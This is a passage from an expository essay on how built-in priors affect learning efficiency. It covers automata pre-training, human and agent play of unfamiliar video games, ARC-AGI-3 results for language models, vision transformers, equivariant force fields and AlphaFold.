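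Each sequence follows its own rule, so a network has to work out that rule from the grids it has already seen and then apply it. It can't succeed by memorising rules. Training on next-token prediction here therefore effectively teaches the network to learn in context.

After 164 million tokens from the automata, the networks trained on ordinary text, keeping all their weights except those that connect to particular tokens. On a large collection of educational web pages, a network with 1.6 billion parameters had 4% lower perplexity than a standard network, and one with 3 billion had 6% lower perplexity. The smaller network matched a standard network's final result 1.3 times as fast, and the larger one 1.6 times as fast, counting the artificial tokens. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, ten times as many, worked less well than starting with the automata.

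The benefit carried over to mathematics and code, though less evenly to solving problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts each, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Most of the gain came from the attention layers, as with brackets. The best automata for code were simpler than those for web text and mathematics, so even this very general prior has to match the task to some extent.

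### What structure is worth as the data grow

The table puts these results on a common scale. Its last column shows how much more data a network without the artificial first stage would need to catch up. The percentages for McCoy and Griffiths are the rough estimates from above, and the data for the small network don't allow an estimate.

| Study and network | Amount of text | Change in perplexity | Extra data needed without the first stage |
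|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Griffiths, small network | 266,000 words | 11% lower | – |
| McCoy and Griffiths, large network | 4.25 million words | 3% lower | 13% |
| McCoy and Griffiths, large network | 8.5 million words | 0.4% lower | 2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 1.6 billion tokens | – | about 50% |
| Lee and colleagues, 1.6 billion parameters | 32 billion tokens | 4% lower | 30% |
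| Lee and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 98 billion tokens | 6% lower | 60% |

McCoy and Griffiths' results fit the usual expectation that a prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but Lee and colleagues' results don't. For their largest network, the improvement in perplexity held up throughout training, and the saving in data grew. The saving grew partly because a network improves more slowly as it trains, so the same lead in perplexity corresponds to more text. But the steady lead after 98 billion tokens still needs explaining.

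Training on automata first must mostly help gradient descent make better use of the text, because the automata supply too little information to account for the gain. A 6% lower perplexity saves about 0.09 bits per token, or roughly 9 billion bits over 98 billion tokens, which is more than the whole human genome holds. The program that generates the automata is tiny by comparison and contains nothing about English. An ideal Bayesian learner with a broad prior could save no more bits by knowing that program in advance than it takes to write the program down. Networks learning parity rules also wasted information in their data.

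That would also explain why the two sets of results differ. Lee and colleagues' networks read each text once and were still improving when training ended, so anything that sped up learning also reduced the amount of text they needed. Automata may not help as much when the supply of text is fixed and a network can go over it many times, as in BabyLM. Network designs and sizes also differ between the studies, so the table doesn't show how the amount of data alone affects the benefit.

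For natural language, then, a generic structural prior seems to be worth between almost nothing and about 60% more data. That is valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but it closes little of Patel's gap. Even if such savings multiplied, reaching a factor of 50,000 would take 23 of the largest one. Brackets and automata can teach a network to keep track of unfinished patterns or to infer a rule from its input, but a network that learns only from text still has to learn the meaning of every one of the 17,096 English words from English text.

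## New video games with and without knowledge of objects

Someone who tries an unfamiliar video game starts with far more relevant knowledge than a network that learns English from text alone. Without being told the rules, the player expects keys to open doors, spikes to hurt and ladders to lead upwards. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such expectations help by changing a game so that players could not rely on them.

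### Disguising the objects

Dubey and colleagues made several versions of a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. Most versions changed only how things looked and kept the same layout, rules and shortest route. Each version had 120 new players, whose only instruction was to finish quickly.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
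|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | – |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
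| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

The most general expectations helped players most. Knowing that a key opens a door was useful: nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so without pictures. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. With every cue masked, they wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and if the slowest players were the ones who left, 20 minutes is an underestimate.

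Dubey and colleagues tried similar disguises on a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to rewards. The full game was too hard for the agents of the time, so they used a smaller one. In a first comparison, new textures raised the number of inputs people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500, while the agent needed about 4 million with either set of textures. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space did not significantly affect the agent.

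The agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the screen and so tends to process matching patches alike. The expectation that similar things look alike was the only human expectation its designers had built in, and the only one that slowed the agent when the game violated it.

Visual cues can't fully explain why people were quicker than the agent. At the rate used in the first comparison, 20 minutes of human play is about 60,000 inputs, so people without any of these cues were still far quicker than an agent playing an easier game. They kept their expectations about gravity and the arrow keys, and presumably considerable general problem-solving skill.

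The same expectations can also mislead players. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### A Bayesian learner with a theory of games

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, wrote expectations of this kind into a Bayesian learner called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). Each of its hypotheses is a complete set of rules for a game, with three parts:

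- **Movement:** whether a class of objects stays still, wanders, flies in a straight line, or chases or avoids something, and how fast.
- **Contact:** what happens when objects of two given classes touch, chosen from 14 kinds of event such as destroying, picking up and teleporting.
- **Ending:** which class of objects has to disappear for the player to win or lose.

With ten classes of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such games, about a tenth of the number of rules on seven bits. EMPA gives them all the same prior probability. Unlike a learner with an equal prior over all rules on seven bits, EMPA can still learn, because its hypotheses contain only general rules. If a blue block destroys the player once, then under every hypothesis that fits, blue blocks will do so again, anywhere on the board and on every later level. The prior therefore helps EMPA learn only by excluding games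 that the rule language can't describe.

EMPA plays by repeating four steps:

1. It scores the possible rules against what has happened so far. For contacts it keeps only the most probable rule. If a rule fails, EMPA adds the simplest condition that would explain the exception, for example that a door opens only for a player who holds a key.
2. It sets itself goals that would settle what it doesn't know. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and one collision is usually enough to learn what a pair does, so EMPA plans to bring about each collision that it hasn't yet seen. It also tries to remove all objects of a class, in case that wins the game. When the player picks something up, it tests the player's collisions again.
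3. It runs its best rules as a simulator and searches for a sequence of moves that reaches one of these goals or wins. It gives credit for partial progress, such as removing one diamond out of five or moving closer to one.
4. It carries out the plan, and makes a new one if the game departs from the simulation in a way that matters.

### EMPA, people and networks on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. All players saw plain coloured blocks, with colours that varied from person to person, so the pictures gave nothing away. The measure of efficiency was

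(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

so a player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on roughly two thirds of them. The networks were far less efficient. Double DQN, a well-known deep reinforcement-learning method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. In a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the median person won all five levels within 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and hadn't won a third after a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA did so only a few times.

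Part of this gap comes from how such networks explore. Double DQN began with random moves and gradually made fewer of them over its first 100,000 steps, by which time most people had long finished. Tsividis and colleagues tried reducing the random moves faster, but that worked less well. They say that these networks were not designed to learn a game in a few minutes, and that they ran the comparison to find out how much a human-like approach could gain.

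The designers supplied a lot of EMPA's knowledge by hand:

- EMPA doesn't look at the screen. It receives a list of objects with their classes, positions and collisions, whereas Double DQN had to work from images.
- It knows from the start which object the player controls, what that object can shoot and which objects are walls.
- Its rules come from a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the language in which the 90 games themselves are written.
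- People designed its system of subgoals, along with some special treatment of projectiles and of items that the player can carry.

EMPA's list of objects specifies which things are objects and which ones are alike, the two kinds of knowledge whose absence hurt Dubey's players most. The comparison with Double DQN therefore doesn't show how much of EMPA's lead comes from its prior over rules and how much from never having to interpret a picture.

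A player that chooses its own examples needs a good way of choosing them as well as a good prior. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with occasional random moves but kept its rule language and list of objects, it failed on about as many games as Double DQN. Removing parts of the planner also made it fail on many more games.

EMPA took few steps but needed a lot of computation, since its planner could use up to 24 hours on one game. It is also narrow, because it assumes that objects affect each other only by touching and that the same contact always has the same result. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where the hypotheses match the world less closely.

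### Learning inside a world model

Networks have since become much faster learners without anyone writing such rules into them. The usual test is Atari 100k, in which an agent gets 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. Each game's score is scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for its agent. SimPLe, a 2019 agent, had a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14.

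EfficientZero V2 starts from random weights and learns a world model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to. One part turns the screen into a list of numbers, the state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward still to come. The agent can try actions inside the model before it takes one in the game.

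It also uses the model to learn more from old play. Suppose that the agent lost a life soon after reaching some position, because it was still playing badly. The low score that followed says little about what a better player could have achieved from there. EfficientZero V2 therefore goes back to the stored position, imagines several continuations with its current skill, and averages their values. A continuation of H moves is worth

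r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

where each r is a predicted reward and V(s_H) is the estimated value of the last imagined state. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 100 moves away counts for 74% of its face value.

Imagined play helps even though it adds no new facts about the game, because a network trained by gradient descent learns little from one pass over an example, as the parity rules showed, and a bit more from each replay. EMPA can learn a contact rule from one collision because its language allows only a few candidate rules, whereas a network has to find the same regularity through many weight adjustments.

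The extra computation is large. EfficientZero V2 trains on 256 stored positions for every move in the game, so it uses each position about 256 times on average. If it runs a new search of 16 imagined moves each time, it makes about 400 million imagined moves for 100,000 real ones.

A wrong model also misleads the agent, and errors build up as the agent imagines further ahead. So during early training, and for the agent's most recent moves, Wang and colleagues use the rewards it actually received. They use imagined values only for older moves. These savings are also possible without planning. BBF, a larger network that replays its experience more often and doesn't plan, had a mean of 2.25, though its median was only 0.92.

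The mean overstates how close EfficientZero V2 comes to human performance. About half of it comes from three games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, and the agent stayed below the human baseline on 11 of the 26 games. It scored 100 points in Private Eye, where the human baseline is nearly 70,000. In Freeway, where random play never scores, it finished with zero, although several weaker agents had scored above 20. An agent can't use a world model to plan towards a reward it has never encountered. EMPA addresses this problem by exploring deliberately, and people address it too, because they tend to walk up to anything that looks like an object.

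Two hours is also much longer than people need, since they can play such games competently after a few minutes. Wang and colleagues found that their agent's lead over other networks shrank when all of them could play for longer, so the method mostly helps when playing time is short.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes it possible to compare people with general-purpose language models. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the games as relying only on a basic grasp of objects, geometry, physics and agents, much the same knowledge that Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as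 green for "go".

The score depends on how many actions a model takes. On each level it finishes, it earns

(h / a)²

where a is its number of actions and h is the median for the people who finished that level. A model that needs ten times as many actions as people would get 1%, though the foundation normally stops a run at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first earns between 0.3% and 6.7%.

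In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so the leading models must rarely have got past the opening levels. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, on a preview of the games, a convolutional network that learned to play by reinforcement learning had the top score, 12.58%.

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average human tester scores 48% on the public games.

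A lack of prior knowledge only partly explains the early failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play and found that the models kept mistaking the new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted moves playing by the old games' rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while holding a wrong theory of what a click did. It carried the theory into the second level and never recovered. Pre-training had given these models a strong prior that didn't match the task, much like the prior that sent Dubey's players straight to the princess.

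Poor memory also lowered the models' scores. Some setups discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the setup so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights. ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and in the adapted one, it can use its developer's tools for managing memory.

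| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the highest scores for November come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup.

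ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the September model played. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, positions, rules and planned moves in its own shorthand. With access to a programming tool, it also wrote small simulators and search programs for individual games. This looks a lot like what EMPA does, except that nobody gave the model a rule language. But the similar notes and programs don't show that the model weighs hypotheses according to Bayes' rule.

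Using few actions was again expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

### How much of the prior came from pre-training

A model that beats the human median on nearly every level must have a prior that suits these games. Under the designers' threshold, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, so luck can't explain the result. The number of actions also doesn't include what the model learned before it played.

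Pre-training can't fully explain high scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the models of March 2026 already had a vast amount of it and scored below 1%. Later results are just as uneven. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of still puzzles, ARC Prize lists 81.7% for Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, and 83.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On ARC-AGI-3, it lists 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small and 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The page doesn't give the setup for each score, so memory may account for some of the difference, but skill at puzzles of this general kind evidently doesn't guarantee an ability to explore.

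The March scores may also understate what those models knew. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games but written as short strings of text instead of grids. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the original test, needed no more steps than people did. Some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly, so the two sets differ in more than format. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reading the grid was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy. But a good strategy can make up for poor spatial reasoning, so the grids may still have been part of the problem.

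Training after pre-training is another likely source. Anthropic has not explained the jump to 30.2% in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons. The foundation had warned that a developer can generate huge numbers of lookalike tasks and train a model on them. It believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test, partly because a Gemini 3 model used the test's code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. A model trained on lookalike games would be a kind of prior-trained network, and its score would mainly reflect how well those games matched the hidden ones. The hidden games deliberately differ from the 25 public ones, which makes a close match harder to achieve but not impossible.

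Most plausibly, pre-training supplied the concepts, such as objects, collisions, goals and a notation for writing rules down, while later training taught the models to test their guesses and better memory let them keep the results. These scores can't separate the three contributions. Separating them would take an experiment like Dubey's for language models, with games that break one familiar expectation at a time. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, calls for new tests of this sort. If a model needed far more actions when objects stopped behaving as they normally do, the increase would show how much it had relied on their normal behavior.

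## Images and molecules, where symmetry is built into the network

The game-playing agent that Dubey and colleagues tested had one human expectation built into its architecture. Designers also build priors into the architectures of networks for photographs, molecules and proteins, and for molecules they often know the task's symmetry exactly.

### How an architecture states a prior

Suppose one layer of a network turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into another of the same size. If the layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, it has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with a single 3 by 3 filter has 9. It slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the nine pixels underneath by the corresponding weight and adds the results to get one output pixel.

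Two assumptions, locality and weight sharing, produce this saving. Locality means each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. With locality alone, the layer would have 8,836 weights, because each output pixel would have up to nine of its own. Weight sharing means the layer uses the same weights at every position. With weight sharing alone, it would have 3,969 weights, one for each possible offset between an input pixel and an output pixel.

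Weight sharing makes the layer equivariant to shifts. A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. If an image moves two pixels to the right, each group of nine pixels meets the same nine weights two pixels further along, so the output also moves two pixels to the right, except at the edges. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all. The label "cat", for instance, should stay the same wherever the cat is.

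A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of an image can detect it everywhere, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn this separately for each position. Li and colleagues proved that fully connected networks need many more examples than convolutional ones on some tasks.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A convolutional layer imposes a hard constraint by applying the same nine weights at every position in an image. It cannot detect one pattern only in the left half and a different pattern only in the right half, so every function that does this has a prior probability of zero.

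A soft preference gives functions that break the symmetry a low prior probability instead of ruling them out. Data augmentation can create this preference by adding transformed copies of the training examples, such as shifted photographs with the same label or rotated molecules with correspondingly rotated forces. A symmetry loss can also create it, by penalizing the network for errors on transformed examples.

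Symmetry can also be a matter of degree. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures how far a layer with weights W departs from it by

‖W(g·x) − g·(Wx)‖ / (‖W‖ ‖x‖)

which is zero under a hard constraint. Dividing by the size of the weights and the input prevents a network from appearing more symmetric just because its numbers are small.

A soft preference for symmetry puts a Bayesian learner at little disadvantage, as in the oatmeal example. A network trained by gradient descent needs more computation, because it has to learn the symmetry from many transformed copies of the training examples, while a constrained network has it from the start.

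### Photographs

In 2020 convolutional networks still gave the best results in large-scale image recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a sentence. Every patch can use information from every other patch starting in the first layer, and the network begins with no information about which patches are neighbours. It keeps a little of the convolutional prior because it applies the same weights to every patch.

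The researchers pre-trained vision transformers on three collections of labelled photographs and then tested them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

| Photographs in pre-training | Accuracy, 86 million weights | Accuracy, 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million photographs, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 303 million, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same photographs. It also used about a quarter of the processor time.

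Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the largest collection to locate the crossover. A small transformer did much worse than a similarly fast convolutional network when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same pattern. The crossover therefore lies between 9 million and 90 million photographs, at least for this way of training. The researchers chose not to add extra measures against overfitting for the smaller subsets, and such measures might have moved the crossover.

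The transformers had learned part of the missing prior from the data. After training, patches close together had similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column. Supplying the two-dimensional grid in advance didn't help. In a test with five labelled examples per category, accuracy was 64.0% with the grid and 64.2% without it. Removing all information about position lowered accuracy only to 61.4%.

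The benefit of a built-in prior can shrink as computation grows, as it did for hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a transformer. One small hybrid reached 84.9% accuracy with less than half the computation that a pure transformer needed for 84.2%. A large hybrid and a pure transformer both reached 87.12% with about fifteen times the small hybrid's computation.

A correct prior can become useless as data accumulate, but it shouldn't become harmful. Convolutional networks fell behind, which suggests that their assumption of locality is only partly right for photographs. Some parts of the trained transformers combined information from most of the image in the first layers, which a small filter cannot do. The two designs differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude that "large scale training trumps inductive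 bias", which fairly describes the results on these photographs but is too broad as a general rule.

More recent work suggests that networks don't become reliably equivariant just by getting bigger. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured how predictably networks' internal representations change when an image changes in a known way, such as in hue or brightness. On one measure, larger convolutional networks did worse than smaller ones, and vision transformers showed no consistent trend. On another, larger networks generally did worse.

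Augmentation also has limits. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) studied networks that outline the objects in a picture, and changed the size of each object separately. Training on these altered pictures made the outlines more consistent but did not guarantee equivariance, even with a penalty for inconsistency. A network can therefore be very accurate on photographs without having the symmetry that is built into a convolutional network.

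### Forces between atoms

Molecules have exact symmetries, and their training examples can take a long time to compute. A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each, from the atoms' positions. Chemists use it to simulate how molecules move, and its training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations. Moving, rotating or mirroring the whole group leaves the energy unchanged, and the forces rotate or mirror with the atoms.

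Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021), in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, built these symmetries into a network called NequIP:

1. The network receives only the arrows from each atom to its neighbours, never absolute positions, so moving the whole group makes no difference.
2. Each atom carries plain numbers, arrows and more complex geometric objects called tensors. For each of these, a fixed rule determines how it changes under rotation.
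3. Atoms pass information to their neighbours through filters. Each filter is a learned function of distance multiplied by a fixed function of direction. All the weights are in the first factor, which rotation doesn't affect.
4. The network combines these objects only by operations that respect rotation. The dot product of two arrows, for example, gives a number, and their cross product gives another arrow. Labels that record whether an object changes sign in a mirror take care of reflections.
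5. The last layer gives one number per atom, and their sum is the energy. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. Forces computed in this way turn with the molecule and conserve energy.

In the most striking result, on water and ice, NequIP trained on 133 structures, while an earlier network, DeepMD, had trained on 133,500. NequIP's force errors were between 10 and 12 meV/Å, compared with 25 to 43 for DeepMD. Its energy errors were larger than DeepMD's, slightly for liquid water but by a factor of about 15 for two of the three kinds of ice. A version that gave energies more weight in training reduced its energy errors, but its force errors then exceeded DeepMD's in three of the four systems. The thousandfold saving in data therefore holds for forces, but not for forces and energies together.

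A structure of N atoms also supplies 3N force components and one energy as labels, so a structure of 83 atoms supplies 250 labels.

To find the source of the improvement, Batzner and colleagues switched off the arrows and tensors, leaving only plain numbers and distances. On aspirin, with 1,000 training structures, the average force error was 41.9 meV/Å with neither, 12.9 with arrows and 8.5 with both. On water, the full network was better at every training set size from 10 to 1,000, and its error also fell faster as the training set grew. This surprised the researchers because earlier methods had mostly shifted the learning curve without changing its slope.

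The version without arrows has the same symmetries in its output as the version with them, because distances don't change when a molecule rotates. But it lacks direction, so in any one layer an atom with two neighbours gets the same information whatever the angle between them. The experiment shows that building in a correct symmetry by discarding useful information works much less well than NequIP's method. It doesn't show how a network with no symmetry constraint would have done.

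### Does the advantage last?

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, on a mechanics problem. Between three and ten solid objects fall and collide, and the network predicts their next positions from their last two. The study compared a standard transformer with one that had equivariance to shifts in position, rotations and reflections built in.

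With practically unlimited data, the best loss for an amount of computation C followed

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the standard network's loss was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget tested (10¹⁶ operations) and 1.8 times at the largest (10¹⁹). To halve its loss, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation. The two exponents are too uncertain to show whether the ratio shrinks as computation grows. If the formulas held up to 10²⁵ operations, the scale of the largest language models of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, but Brehmer and colleagues decline to extrapolate that far.

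The factor of 13 would be smaller in practice. Equivariant networks use the hardware less efficiently, so two networks with the same number of operations could differ almost tenfold in training time. The equivariant network may also have benefited from its geometric building blocks, which can represent free fall and the drift of a solid object with very few parts.

In a second experiment, the researchers held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training scenes from roughly 370 to about 37 million. The equivariant network's lead grew as the data became scarcer. Augmentation closed this gap completely when the standard network went over its examples thousands of times, with new random rotations and shifts each time. When the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its lead. Augmentation could therefore make up for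 a shortage of data but not of computation.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents they fitted.

| Network | What it builds in about rotation | Computation exponent | Computation needed to halve the loss | Data needed to halve the loss |
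|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | nothing | 0.14 | 132 times as much | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | numbers and arrows | 0.17 | 55 times | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.26 | 15 times | 4 times |
| eSEN | numbers, arrows and tensors | 0.40 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |

The data column applies when only data are limited. Unlike Brehmer and colleagues, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware, and the more elaborate equivariant networks still improved faster.

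Soft preferences for symmetry didn't change the exponent for computation. A symmetry loss with five rotated copies of each example made the plain network slightly better at using data, but it took six times the computation, so the loss was about 29% higher at any given compute budget. In another test, networks trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data. The plain network eventually overfitted unless the data was augmented. With augmentation it improved at the same rate as with fresh data, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

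Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave symmetry for a network to discover. Their evidence is strong for the networks they tried, but the exponents differ most among the three networks that respect rotation. Going from no constraint to the simplest constraint raises the exponent by only 0.03, while going from GemNet-OC to eSEN raises it by 0.15. As with NequIP, much of the benefit seems to come from how richly a network can describe geometry once the symmetry is in place.

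Unconstrained networks can also do better than their plain network did. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for materials, from a force field that doesn't have rotation built in. Small violations of symmetry still affect its accuracy. In calculations that shift atoms slightly, averaging over shifts that should be equivalent can more than halve the error.

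The same work found that another constraint, deriving forces from the energy, was worth keeping. Versions that predicted forces directly often had better training and validation scores but did consistently worse on the benchmark's tasks. Directly predicted forces may not conserve energy, and ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this problem. Unconstrained force fields can now compete with constrained ones, but designers still have to decide separately whether to build in each physical constraint.

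### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

The best-known case of designers removing a constraint that had worked comes from protein structure prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

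Its last stage gives every amino acid in the chain a position and an orientation, called a frame. The network compares points measured from these frames, so rotating or moving the whole protein doesn't affect its calculations. It then updates each frame relative to its current orientation, which makes the whole step equivariant. The network enforces chemical bonds less strictly. The pieces of the chain can separate during the computation, but a penalty in training discourages impossible bonds, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain.

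*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that uses diffusion, the gradual removal of noise, and has no frames, equivariance or penalty for impossible bonds. In training, the network receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. It learns the geometry of neighbouring atoms when the noise is small and the overall shape when the noise is large. Training on randomly rotated and shifted structures replaces the built-in symmetry.

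The main reason for the change was that AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, drugs and metal ions, which don't suit frames designed for amino acids. Abramson and colleagues had also noticed that removing most of this machinery from AlphaFold 2 reduced its accuracy only modestly. The new network learned local geometry quickly. It reached 97% of its best performance on structure within single chains in the first 20,000 training steps, but took 60,000 to reach that level on contacts between proteins.

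Dropping the constraints led to errors. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms (a property called chirality), and AlphaFold 3 predicted the wrong form in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark, although its input contained the correct form and its ranking of answers penalised such errors. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other, and it predicted compact structure in regions that have none. The developers greatly reduced this last error by training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which draws such regions as long loose loops, so that the new network learned to do the same.

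AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on proteins and their complexes, but too much else had changed to attribute the improvement to removing the constraints. It also kept some built-in geometry. Jumper and colleagues had arranged an earlier stage of AlphaFold 2 around triangles of amino acids, because the three distances between any three points must be consistent with each other, and AlphaFold 3 keeps that stage's processing almost unchanged.

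### When the symmetry is broken

A hard constraint is dangerous when the task has less symmetry than the designer assumed. For example, gravity makes one direction special for the falling objects that Brehmer and colleagues studied. A perfect ball at rest looks the same after any rotation about its centre, so if the designer leaves gravity out of the input, an equivariant network's prediction must also be unchanged by those rotations. The network can therefore predict only that the ball stays where it is, but a real ball falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second. A million recordings of falling balls would not change this prediction, while an unconstrained network would learn the direction of gravity from a few.

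Brehmer and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. The laws of motion are symmetric when gravity and the scene rotate together. This works only if the designer knows what breaks the symmetry.

A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, so NequIP can treat them alike. AlphaFold 2 has to distinguish them, because living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, so the mirror image of a correct protein structure is wrong. A loss that compared only distances between atoms could not distinguish a structure from its mirror image. AlphaFold 2's loss compares atom positions in each amino acid's frame of reference, which Jumper and colleagues identify as the main reason its predicted structures have the correct handedness.

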